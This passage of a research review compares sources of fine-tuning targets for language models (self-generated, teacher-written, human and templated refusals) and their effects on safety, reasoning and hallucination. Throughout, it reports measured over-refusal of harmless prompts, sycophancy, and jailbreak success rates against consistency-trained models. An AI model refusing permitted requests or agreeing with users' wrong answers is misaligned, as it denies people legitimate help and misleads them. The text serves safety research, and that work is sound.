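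This is surprising, because a model's own answers should change it the least, and it seems to conflict with the benefits of rewriting that Yang and colleagues found. But a response falls in the danger zone only when the model both complies and answers well. The model trained on human answers also lost its safeguards, and its responses may have stayed out of the danger zone mostly because they were worse. The result therefore shows that losing refusals is more dangerous when the model remains capable, but not that human-written targets protect refusals better.

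With a single teacher, the 70B model gave a smaller share of dangerous responses when the teacher was medium-sized instead of small, but with several teachers, the share rose as they got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each follow a sensible safety policy, but that a mixture of their answers gives the student conflicting signals. They can't separate this effect from that of other differences between the teachers, such as writing style, and they tested only one family of students.

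A bigger weakness is that the judge was the same 70B Llama model that generated some of the training data and served as one of the students. Elsewhere in the study, it clearly preferred its own summaries to those of other models. If it also favors Llama-like text when judging answers to harmful questions, it may have overcounted the dangerous responses from models trained on Llama's text. The researchers say that human checks would make the conclusions more reliable.

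### Rehearsing old behaviour

A developer can leave the new task's targets unchanged and mix in examples of the behaviour they want to preserve. Qi and colleagues added existing safety examples to Alpaca when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of responses with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, but stayed well above the original model's 5.5%.

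The original safety data would be an obvious choice, but developers rarely release it. *GR-SAP*, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, has the model write a substitute:

1. Prompt the model to write safety-related questions, then have it answer them.
2. Remove duplicate and irrelevant questions, as well as those with unusually high or low perplexity.
3. Use a guard model to find unsafe answers, and revise them instead of throwing them out.
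4. Draw about half of the examples from the revised answers where there are enough, and half from those that were already safe.
5. Make these examples 10% of the fine-tuning data.

The unrevised answers work somewhat like a penalty on change, because training on a frozen copy's safe answers discourages the model from moving away from them. The revised answers instead teach the model to refuse requests that the copy would have answered, which could leave the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

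The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses after training on five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, which the researchers mixed in at the same 10% rate.

| | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | *GR-SAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

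Three of the four models did best with their own data, while Mistral did slightly better with Aegis. BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe, so a dataset's label doesn't reliably predict its effect. Of the four, only OLMo 2 has public training data, which allowed a comparison with its original safety examples. Those gave a rate of 0.6%, almost the same as *GR-SAP*.

These results don't show that self-generation caused the improvement, because the datasets also differ in their questions, quality and how carefully anyone checked the answers. The effect on the new tasks was usually small, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. The main measures were harmful responses and task accuracy, which wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

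Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, tested rehearsal without aiming it at safety. Their method, SA-SFT, mixes the new task's data with an equal amount of everyday questions and answers written by the frozen model. They trained five models on a mixture of tasks such as translation and summarisation. SA-SFT gave the best result in 40 of 50 tests of general ability, beating two existing chat datasets and a method that freezes some layers.

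The effect of rehearsal depended on which model wrote the text. Training Llama 3 8B on the new tasks alone cut its GSM8K score from 75.8% to 65.6%. Adding dialogues it had written itself kept the score at 74.2%, while dialogues by Llama 3 70B gave 72.8% and those by Qwen2.5 7B gave 62.4%. Removing all the mathematics, logic and code from the model's own dialogues barely changed the result (73.7%), so the benefit came mostly from the text being familiar to the model rather than from practice on similar problems.

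Sun and colleagues didn't test refusals, so SA-SFT's effect on them is unknown. General dialogues presumably contain few harmful requests, so the model would get little practice refusing them. Sun and colleagues also warn that a model's own text can contain unsafe material, which training might reinforce.

### Why do some refusals last longer?

Developers can also try to teach refusals that survive later training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that standard refusals are fragile because they are repetitive. About half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses.

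Researchers trained a base model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a safe response written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. This suggests that it can learn a stock refusal as a string to repeat, without learning much about what makes a request harmful.

In the main experiment, three base models first trained on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. Some models learned fixed refusals, and others learned the usual answers of the base model's instruction-tuned sibling. In a third version, called NEST, the models learned answers the sibling gave when instructed to analyse how and why each request was harmful. The sibling's answers are synthetic targets because its weights differ from the base model's. All the models then trained on another 10,000 harmless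 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before and after this second round.

| | Fixed refusals | Sibling's usual answers | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3, 74.8 | 46.5, 63.8 | 28.8, 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9, 86.5 | 18.3, 73.2 | 10.5, 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9, 79.8 | 37.7, 68.7 | 35.1, 60.6 |

NEST gave the safest model at both stages in every row. But the rates still rose a great deal, and much of NEST's final advantage came from a better start. The sibling's usual answers led to a smaller rise than NEST for Qwen and Mistral, and NEST had the smallest rise only for Llama. The evidence that NEST's refusals last longer is therefore weaker than it looks from the final rates alone.

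On XSTest, the Llama model trained with NEST had a similar over-refusal rate to the one trained on fixed refusals, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. The NEST model also kept more of its refusals when the later training was on mathematics.

A very safe model can still lose its refusals quickly. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This cut Mistral's harmful responses to nearly zero, but after further training on harmless data, the rate of harmful responses rose to 75.4% with standard preference data and 71.3% with pairs chosen from the model's own samples.

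Perplexity roughly predicts which targets will have lasting safety effects. The researchers measured the perplexity of the safety-trained model's answers under the original base model, where lower perplexity means the answers were more predictable. Within each setting, lower perplexity went with a smaller later rise in harmfulness, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all settings, the correlation was only 0.28, and reducing perplexity below about 3 brought little further benefit. The researchers recommend using perplexity to screen possible targets before testing safety directly.

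## Who should write the refusals?

A model that has already had some safety training can usually write good refusals for its own fine-tuning. It also tends to lose less reasoning ability when trained on its own refusals than on another model's. But this doesn't stop it from declining harmless requests. How often it does so seems to depend more on which harmless prompts the training data includes and how the refusals are worded.

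### People and fixed templates

People can write refusals that follow a developer's policy closely, but only if the policy is precise. In its 2024 work on rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during RL, OpenAI reported that safety data from annotators without precise instructions could make a model overly cautious or judgemental. It also noted that changing the desired behaviour could mean paying people to add or relabel data.

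In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call this second problem "specification staleness". Models trained on a stored set of answers learn the old policy even after the developer has changed it. Any stored dataset can become outdated this way, but human-written answers take the longest to replace. A 0.6-billion-parameter model used by Lee and colleagues wrote its whole safety training set in 27 minutes.

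Fixed templates take little effort to write and are consistent, but a model can learn the words without learning when to use them, as the earlier experiments with stock refusals suggested. DirectRefusal, a method for reasoning models, puts the same short piece of reasoning before each of 1,000 existing refusals, so the model learns to refuse without first reasoning about the request. This makes models much safer on harmful prompts, but it makes them refuse many harmless ones too.

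### How ThinkSafe produces its targets

ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, is meant for models that have become less safe after training to reason. They suspect that such a model can still recognise a harmful request, but that its habit of following instructions usually wins. The method has five steps:

1. Take harmful and harmless prompts from an existing safety dataset.
2. Before each harmful prompt, add "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Then sample a response, including its reasoning trace, from a frozen copy of the model.
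3. Sample a response to each harmless prompt with nothing added.
4. Discard any response that the guard model Llama-Guard-3 labels unsafe.
5. Remove the added instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and responses.

The instruction is essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five responses to each prompt without the instruction, keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's safety average, which includes over-refusal and is better when lower, worsened slightly from 19.6% to 21.3%. The rule mostly keeps prompts the model already handles well. It keeps 59% of the prompts the model answers safely nine times out of ten, but only 3% of those it answers safely half the time.

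The exact wording matters less, as long as the instruction is direct. Putting the instruction after the prompt worked about as well. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent led to noticeably worse safety, perhaps because the model had to do more than refuse.

### ThinkSafe against templates and teachers

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with DirectRefusal and two methods that use a teacher, SafeChain and STAR-1. SafeChain trains on 40,000 examples with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. For STAR-1, a larger teacher wrote reasoning guided by safety policies, and a judge model selected 1,000 examples for training.

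The table gives results for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the main comparison. The HarmBench columns show the percentage of harmful responses, and the XSTest columns show the percentage of safe prompts refused. The reasoning columns show the average score on four math and science tests.

| | 0.6B, HarmBench | 0.6B, XSTest | 0.6B, reasoning | 8B, HarmBench | 8B, XSTest | 8B, reasoning |
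|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 35.1 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 43.9 | 83.6 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 58.6 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe had the lowest HarmBench rate at both sizes and barely increased over-refusal. But on the 0.6B model, its advantage over DirectRefusal came entirely from refusing fewer harmless prompts. Averaged over the three harmful-prompt benchmarks, DirectRefusal's rate was 30.7% and ThinkSafe's was 37.4%, mainly because DirectRefusal did much better on StrongREJECT. On the 8B model, ThinkSafe was clearly better, with an average of 5.6% compared with DirectRefusal's 18.1%.

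The results were similar for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. ThinkSafe cut their safety averages from 17.4% to 3.0% and from 19.7% to 5.6%, while their reasoning scores changed by less than half a point. STAR-1 beat ThinkSafe on safety for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, averaging 13.6% to ThinkSafe's 19.1%. That model lost about three points of reasoning with STAR-1 and almost none with ThinkSafe.

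These comparisons don't isolate the effect of who wrote the targets, because the methods also use different prompts and amounts of data. SafeChain's poor results may be due more to its filter than to its teacher. The filter keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. The same rule failed when the model wrote its own responses without a refusal instruction.

In a better-matched test, SafePath used the same prompts as ThinkSafe. SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the response untrained. With Qwen3-8B, the safety average, where lower is safer, was 11.5% for SafePath and 4.5% for ThinkSafe, and reasoning scores were almost equal. Training on complete refusals in the model's own words therefore improves safety more than training on a fixed opening does.

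The best evidence on authorship comes from training Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on each other's data. The DeepSeek model's safety average fell by 14.3 points with the Qwen model's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. The Qwen model's text was therefore the better safety teacher. But both models lost reasoning ability, and training on the DeepSeek model's data cost the Qwen model 22.6 points. An exchange between a 7B and an 8B model gave a similar result. (These datasets included answers to harmless prompts, so the refusals alone may not have caused the loss.)

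Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with methods that sample throughout training, using the 0.6B model.

| | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| GRPO, rewarded by the guard model | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

The hours for both versions of ThinkSafe include generating the data. In the last version, the model learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible token at each position in its harmless answers, instead of only raising the probability of the sampled tokens. This left the reasoning score slightly above the 45.0 the model had before training, so a frozen dataset can do about as well as fresh samples here in a fraction of the time.

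### When are the model's own refusals closer than a teacher's?

A model's own accepted answers are the closest possible targets to its existing behaviour, but the refusal instruction moves them somewhat further away. Lee and colleagues work out when the resulting data is still closer to the original model than a teacher's filtered data. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. The teacher's average KL divergence minus ThinkSafe's is

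(1 − λ)B + λT − λS

where B and T are the teacher's extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and S is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. "Extra" means beyond the minimum cost of passing the filter. ThinkSafe's targets are closer whenever this expression is positive.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, the teacher's extra divergence was 1.31 nats and the instruction's was 0.21. If half the prompts are harmful and the teacher matches the model perfectly on the harmless ones, ThinkSafe's average extra divergence is lower by 0.5 × 1.31 − 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.55 nats.

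Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on S. If the instruction multiplies the probability of every acceptable refusal by the same factor, S is zero. Otherwise, S is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V is the variance of those factors divided by the square of their mean. In the example, the instruction makes A ten times more likely and B forty times more likely. The mean factor, weighted by how often the model would write each without the instruction, is 15. V is therefore 0.56, and S is at most 0.44 nats, about twice its actual value.

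The condition concerns distance and doesn't guarantee better results. The DeepSeek model became safer when trained on another model's refusals than on its own, so the closest targets don't always improve safety the most.

ThinkSafe needs a model that can produce a reasonable refusal when told to, so Lee and colleagues expect it to work poorly on base models that have had no safety training. Some base models refuse many harmful requests without being told to, so it might work on those. The method also inherits the guard model's mistakes, although replacing Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard made little difference. Lee and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts and trained only with LoRA, so the results may not apply to long conversations or full fine-tuning.

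### What about prompts the model won't refuse?

Some prompts don't produce a refusal even with the instruction. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Safety for Whom?* while training Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. For example, they wanted it to explain the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, but refuse to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious.

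Given one attempt at each of 40,293 prompts and an instruction to refuse, the model produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of them (19.88%). A developer who drops these prompts may lose the ones where the model most needs training.

This failure rate is far higher than the 0.16% that Lee and colleagues found when they filtered the same model's responses to harmful prompts. Their filter, a guard model, accepted any safe response, while López-Ávila and colleagues required a refusal. The subject of the prompts probably matters too. Before training, the model refused only 9.5% of the political test prompts that it was supposed to refuse, so the new policy required it to refuse requests it usually accepted.

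López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs:

- Retrying. The model gets another attempt with the same instruction, then further attempts with a stronger one. This left 79 prompts without a refusal, or 0.20%.
- Borrowing. A failed prompt gets a neutral refusal that the model wrote for a different prompt. This fills every gap cheaply, but the borrowed text works much like a template because it says nothing specific about the new request.

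Retrying keeps each refusal relevant to its prompt, so it seems preferable when there is enough compute for the extra sampling. However, López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either repair produces a better final model. Repeated instructions may also push the model towards refusals it would otherwise be very unlikely to write, which would increase the divergence described above.

### Harmless prompts need targets too

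After four epochs on the retried refusals alone, the model refused 84.8% of the political test prompts. Its average rate of unsafe responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though none of its training prompts came from those benchmarks. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Although the model had written most of its refusals for the specific prompts, it became almost as indiscriminate as the small model trained on templates.

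In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) found a similar trade-off with general jailbreaks. They sampled 64 responses from the model for each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, and three guard models voted on whether each response was harmful. Just under half the prompts drew both harmful and safe responses, and only these were useful, since each exposed a weakness and also supplied a safe target. They ranked these prompts by the share of harmful responses and trained on the hardest half, using one safe response to each as the target.

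They then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The targets for these prompts were the model's own helpful answers. Another run used a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the percentages of harmless prompts refused.

| | Attacks succeeding | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
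|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hardest refusals only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest refusals and harmless answers | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random refusals and harmless answers | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Hardest refusals only | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Hardest refusals and harmless answers | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
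| Random refusals and harmless answers | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Adding harmless answers reversed much of the over-refusal with a fairly small loss of safety, but both models still refused far more than before training. Choosing the hardest prompts stopped more attacks but also caused more refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, so it's unclear whether this selection teaches the models to recognise harm better or just makes them more cautious. Training on ordinary harmless prompts alone raised refusals of jailbreak-like prompts by at most 10 points, so most of the increase came from training on refusals rather than from fine-tuning in general.

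All the targets in these experiments came from the model being trained, so the results don't show whether answers to harmless prompts would work as well if they came from another source. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this by adding about 5,000 harmless prompts to their refusal data, with answers from either SafeChain or Qwen3-8B itself. At the fourth epoch, the model refused 15.2% of safe XSTest prompts when trained on SafeChain's answers and 5.2% when trained on its own. When borrowed refusals filled the gaps in the harmful data, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%.

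The two sets had almost identical prompts, but only the model's own answers had been checked to make sure they weren't refusals, so the check may explain some of the improvement. In a related test, checking the model's own answers to another set of harmless prompts brought no significant further benefit, which makes authorship a more likely explanation. The 10-point fall is only slightly larger than the biggest difference between runs with different random seeds, which was 8 points. The fall of about 21 points is harder to attribute to chance.

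López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model to keep its predictions close to those of the frozen copy at each position in an answer, rather than to imitate the answer in the usual way. The model's own answers worked better for this than external ones, plausibly because they cover the kinds of context the model reaches when it answers by itself.

The model trained on refusals and its own harmless answers also gave slightly more unsafe responses than the one trained with SafeChain's, but this difference was much smaller than the loss of safety from adding harmless data at all. After twelve epochs, the model trained with its own answers refused only 3.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 20.6% of its responses to general harmful prompts were unsafe. That isn't much better than the 26.3% before training, although it still refused 76.0% of the political prompts. The refusal-only model's near-perfect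 safety score seems to have come mostly from refusing almost anything suspicious.

A method can keep both error rates low, though, as ThinkSafe did with the same Qwen model. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that ThinkSafe trained on general harmful prompts, much like those in the benchmarks, while their own training prompts were all political.

When a policy has a narrow boundary, training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts can reduce unnecessary refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues generated harmless counterparts to their harmful political prompts and added about 5,000 of them to the training data, with the model's own answers. On 1,539 new pairs, the refusal rate for harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but the rate for harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

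### Reusing the answer to a plain request

Consistency training gets refusals from the model without telling it to refuse. If the model refuses a plain harmful request, a developer can train it to give the same refusal when the request is surrounded by distracting jailbreak text, such as a role-play scenario. ThinkSafe instead adds text when it samples the refusal and removes that text for training.

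Irpan and colleagues made several jailbreak versions of requests from HarmBench. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, one epoch of training reduced the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The method only works if the model already refuses the plain request. Without filtering for this, training could make the model consistently unsafe.

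They called these targets "fresh" because the model wrote them just before training. They also tested "stale" targets from the previous generation of models, training Gemma 3 on targets from Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before training, after training on stale targets, and after training on fresh ones.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
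|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm attacks succeeding | 88.8, 3.9, 33.7 | 76.4, 6.1, 11.0 | 67.8, 11.2, 2.9 |
| WildGuardTest attacks succeeding | 51.4, 18.7, 20.3 | 55.5, 17.4, 18.4 | 47.2, 13.9, 8.4 |
| XSTest prompts answered | 89.5, 83.7, 86.0 | 93.0, 83.3, 93.0 | 89.5, 82.6, 77.9 |
| WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | 98.1, 81.9, 92.4 | 97.1, 69.9, 89.4 | 98.1, 87.5, 73.1 |

Neither source was consistently better. Stale targets made the Gemma models safer but less willing to answer harmless prompts, and fresh targets did the same to Gemini. Some of this may reflect the choice of training settings, since Irpan and colleagues picked the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other tests. They say some Gemini runs with fresh targets had milder effects on both. The harmless-prompt tests were also small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak.

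Fresh targets had a much clearer advantage against sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The stale targets came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Training on them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic. Training on fresh targets left its accuracy at 89.1% and made it less sycophantic. In the jailbreak experiments, models trained on stale targets scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than those trained on fresh ones. So training on a much older model's text can do a lot of damage, but refusals from the previous generation seem much less harmful. The experiments differ in task, so the teacher's age may not fully explain the gap.

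Irpan and colleagues also tried a version with no written targets, which trains the model's internal activations on the jailbreak to resemble its activations on the plain request. With this version, attacks on Gemini succeeded 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% with fresh written targets, but the model answered 88.3% of harmless prompts instead of 75.5%.

### Does the form of a refusal matter more than its author?

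Templates and self-generated refusals differ in form as well as authorship. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the form but kept the author the same. They had Llama 3.3 70B edit each of 256 responses to harmful requests, taken from an existing safety dataset, into several versions. Some versions kept only the refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and others kept only the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained base models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca.

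A model trained only on rationales can still decline. When one such model was asked how to blow up a house, it warned that this was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions, but never said that it couldn't help. It did explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on statements followed by rationales refused both requests.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful MaliciousInstruct requests the model complied with, followed by the percentage of safe XSTest prompts it answered.

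| Form of the refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 2, 48 | 1, 56 |
| Statement, then rationale | 2, 39 | 0, 49 |
| Rationale, then statement | 4, 60 | 2, 60 |
| Rationale only | 6, 71 | 6, 75 |
| Rationale in general terms | 2, 66 | 3, 69 |
| Rationale that names the harmful act | 5, 80 | 8, 83 |

Removing the opening statement made both models answer many more harmless prompts, though they also complied with a few more harmful ones. On four other safety benchmarks, average harmful compliance with rationales alone was within one point of that with statements and rationales together. The models answered the most harmless prompts when the rationales named the harmful act.

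Kim and Kim think that stock refusal statements teach models to react to superficial features of a request. If every training prompt containing "shoot" leads to the same apology, the model may learn to apologise whenever the word appears. The effect of the rationale's position fits this explanation, because a model that gives the rationale first has to state what is wrong with the request before refusing, rather than refusing before it has written anything about the request.

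These were base models with very little safety training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern assistant. The judge also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures, which makes the models look less helpful than they would under some other scoring rules.

Lee and colleagues found a related effect in reasoning models when they removed the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept the final answers. The safety average, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8B version, whose reasoning score also fell by about 3.5 points. Each model wrote its own refusals in both conditions, so self-generated answers weren't enough without the reasoning that led to them. The 0.6B Qwen model was an exception, since it became slightly safer without the traces, although its reasoning got worse.

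At least in these experiments, the way refusals are written therefore seems to matter more for which requests a model refuses, while the swap between the Qwen and DeepSeek models suggests that who writes them matters more for which other abilities the model loses. A developer who can't sample refusals from the model itself could still avoid stock openings and have the teacher explain what is wrong with each request. This should reduce over-refusal, even if it doesn't protect the model's reasoning.

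## What makes a set of targets good or bad, whatever its source?

The source of a set of targets only roughly predicts how well they will work. Targets can fail in at least five ways, and targets from a source that avoids one problem often have another.

| Property | What a developer wants | Where the weakness usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right answers reached by sound reasoning | Self-generated targets, especially on hard prompts |
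| Knowledge | Facts that the model already knows or can find in the prompt | Human-written targets, and synthetic ones from a better-informed teacher |
| Diversity | Many subjects and ways of answering | Model-written targets, especially after repeated rounds |
| Inherited traits | No habits that the developer didn't intend | Text from a closely related model, including a prompted copy of the student |
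| Fit | Text close to what the student would write | Human-written targets |

### Correctness

To check a solution against a reference, a program first has to find the final answer. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) took the last number in each mathematics solution, since that is usually the answer. For other tasks, they used a small Qwen model to identify the chosen option in each solution.

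Open questions are harder to check because a right answer can take many forms, so developers often use another model as a judge. *Imprinting* (2026) studies whether a teacher's behaviour carries over to a student through ordinary science questions. It compares exam answers with the official ones and uses Gemma 4 31B to judge whether answers to open questions agree with a reference. Lambert notes that models are inconsistent judges and tend to favour their own text, so it is sensible that the judge comes from a different model family from the models in the experiment.

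A correct final answer can hide wrong reasoning. A model asked for (3 + 5) × 2 might write that 3 + 5 is 9 and that 9 × 2 is 16. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution passes. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to pass by luck. A model that guesses at random among five options has a 67% chance of being right at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). This may partly explain why Mistral's own answers to common-sense questions, described earlier, contained so much unsound reasoning.

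Showing the teacher the right answer makes checking its final answer even less informative. Ren, Chen and Liu showed teachers the answer for nearly every task except mathematics, and told them to write as though they had not been given it. The final answers were then almost certain to pass, even if a teacher had worked backwards to justify them.

Filtering also favours easy prompts. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it attempts each question once, 90% of the correct answers are to easy questions. If it makes ten attempts and the developer keeps one correct answer per question, the filtered set includes nearly all the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones, so the easy share falls to 61%. Keeping every correct answer would return the easy share to 90%. Extra sampling therefore reduces the bias only if the developer also limits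 the number of answers per question.

The same bias can affect comparisons between teachers. *Imprinting* kept a question only if all four versions of its teacher answered it correctly at least once. This made the comparison fairer, because every student got the same questions, but it left fewer hard ones. Each version had four attempts at each exam question. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, all four versions would succeed at least once on 99% of the questions. With a 20% chance, they would do so on only 12%.

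Occasional wrong answers from a good teacher seem to do little harm. Ren, Chen and Liu trained models on all of GPT-4's mathematics answers, on only the correct ones, and on a set that replaced the wrong ones with rewritten reference solutions. Removing or replacing the wrong answers improved results by less than 2% overall. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' findings on database queries, although both experiments used capable teachers.

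### Facts the model doesn't know

A target can be true and still teach a model to make things up. If the model never learned where someone was born, a target that names the town trains it to give a specific answer even when it doesn't know one. The model may then make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Each time, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the questions into four groups:

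- Highly known: the most likely answer was always right.
- Maybe known: the most likely answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: the most likely answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was.
- Unknown: no answer was right.

They then trained the model on equal-sized sets from each group. The table shows its accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and after 50 epochs, by which time it had learned every training example.

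| Training questions | Share of the original data | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 23% | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 17% | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 36% | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| All four, in their natural proportions | 100% | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Accuracy fell even on facts that the model could reliably recall before. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

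The timing matters because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped early, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. With longer training, the unknown examples became harmful. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

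Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole dataset, and u is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half the dataset is unknown. If the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 = 40.1%. Once it has learned the remaining unknown examples, this falls to 36.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, though by less.

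The obvious remedies are to stop early or remove the unknown facts. But a developer shouldn't keep only what the model knows best, because training on the "maybe known" group gave better results than training on the "highly known" one. This is another reason to avoid a filter that keeps mostly easy prompts. (The experiment used one base model and very short answers, and 50 epochs is far more than most developers use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary assistant training.)

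### Using the model's own knowledge

A developer could avoid training a model on facts it doesn't know by having the model write its own targets. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this first with short biographies and Llama 2 7B, a base model. They split each biography into separate claims and measured the share that were correct. The model's own biographies scored 39.1%, and those it wrote while able to look up documents scored 55.4%.

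The more accurate biographies made worse training targets. After training on them, the model scored 35.7% without the documents, compared with 37.9% after training on biographies written from memory. The gap is small, but most people would expect the opposite result.

The main SFT experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions from OpenAssistant, each with the best human answer. To get the base model's own answers, Lin and colleagues showed it five similar instructions with human answers, then sampled ten responses. They also tried a mixture, which used the model's own answers for prompts that called for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and human answers for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon.

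| | Human answers | Model's own answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the model trained on human answers | 50.0 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| Biographies, share of claims correct | 44.7 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| Factual prompts from AlpacaEval, share correct | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| FAVA, another set of factual prompts, share correct | 54.4 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Correct and wrong claims per biography | 21.1, 26.8 | 19.6, 20.6 | 19.9, 19.5 |

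In the biographies, the mixture cut wrong claims by 27% and correct ones by only 6%. It didn't help on FAVA. Sorting the prompts seems to matter, because when Lin and colleagues combined human and self-generated answers for every prompt, the win rate fell to 47.6% and the biography score to 48.4%. The mixture kept its advantage after a round of ordinary preference training, with a biography score of 46.3%, compared with 42.3% without it.

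Almost half the claims in the base model's own biographies were wrong before fine-tuning. Training on these claims probably does limited damage because the model was already inclined to make them, but it won't correct them. All three fine-tuned models had a lower share of correct claims than the base model with five example biographies in its prompt (53.1%). The fine-tuned models wrote more, and many of the extra claims were wrong.

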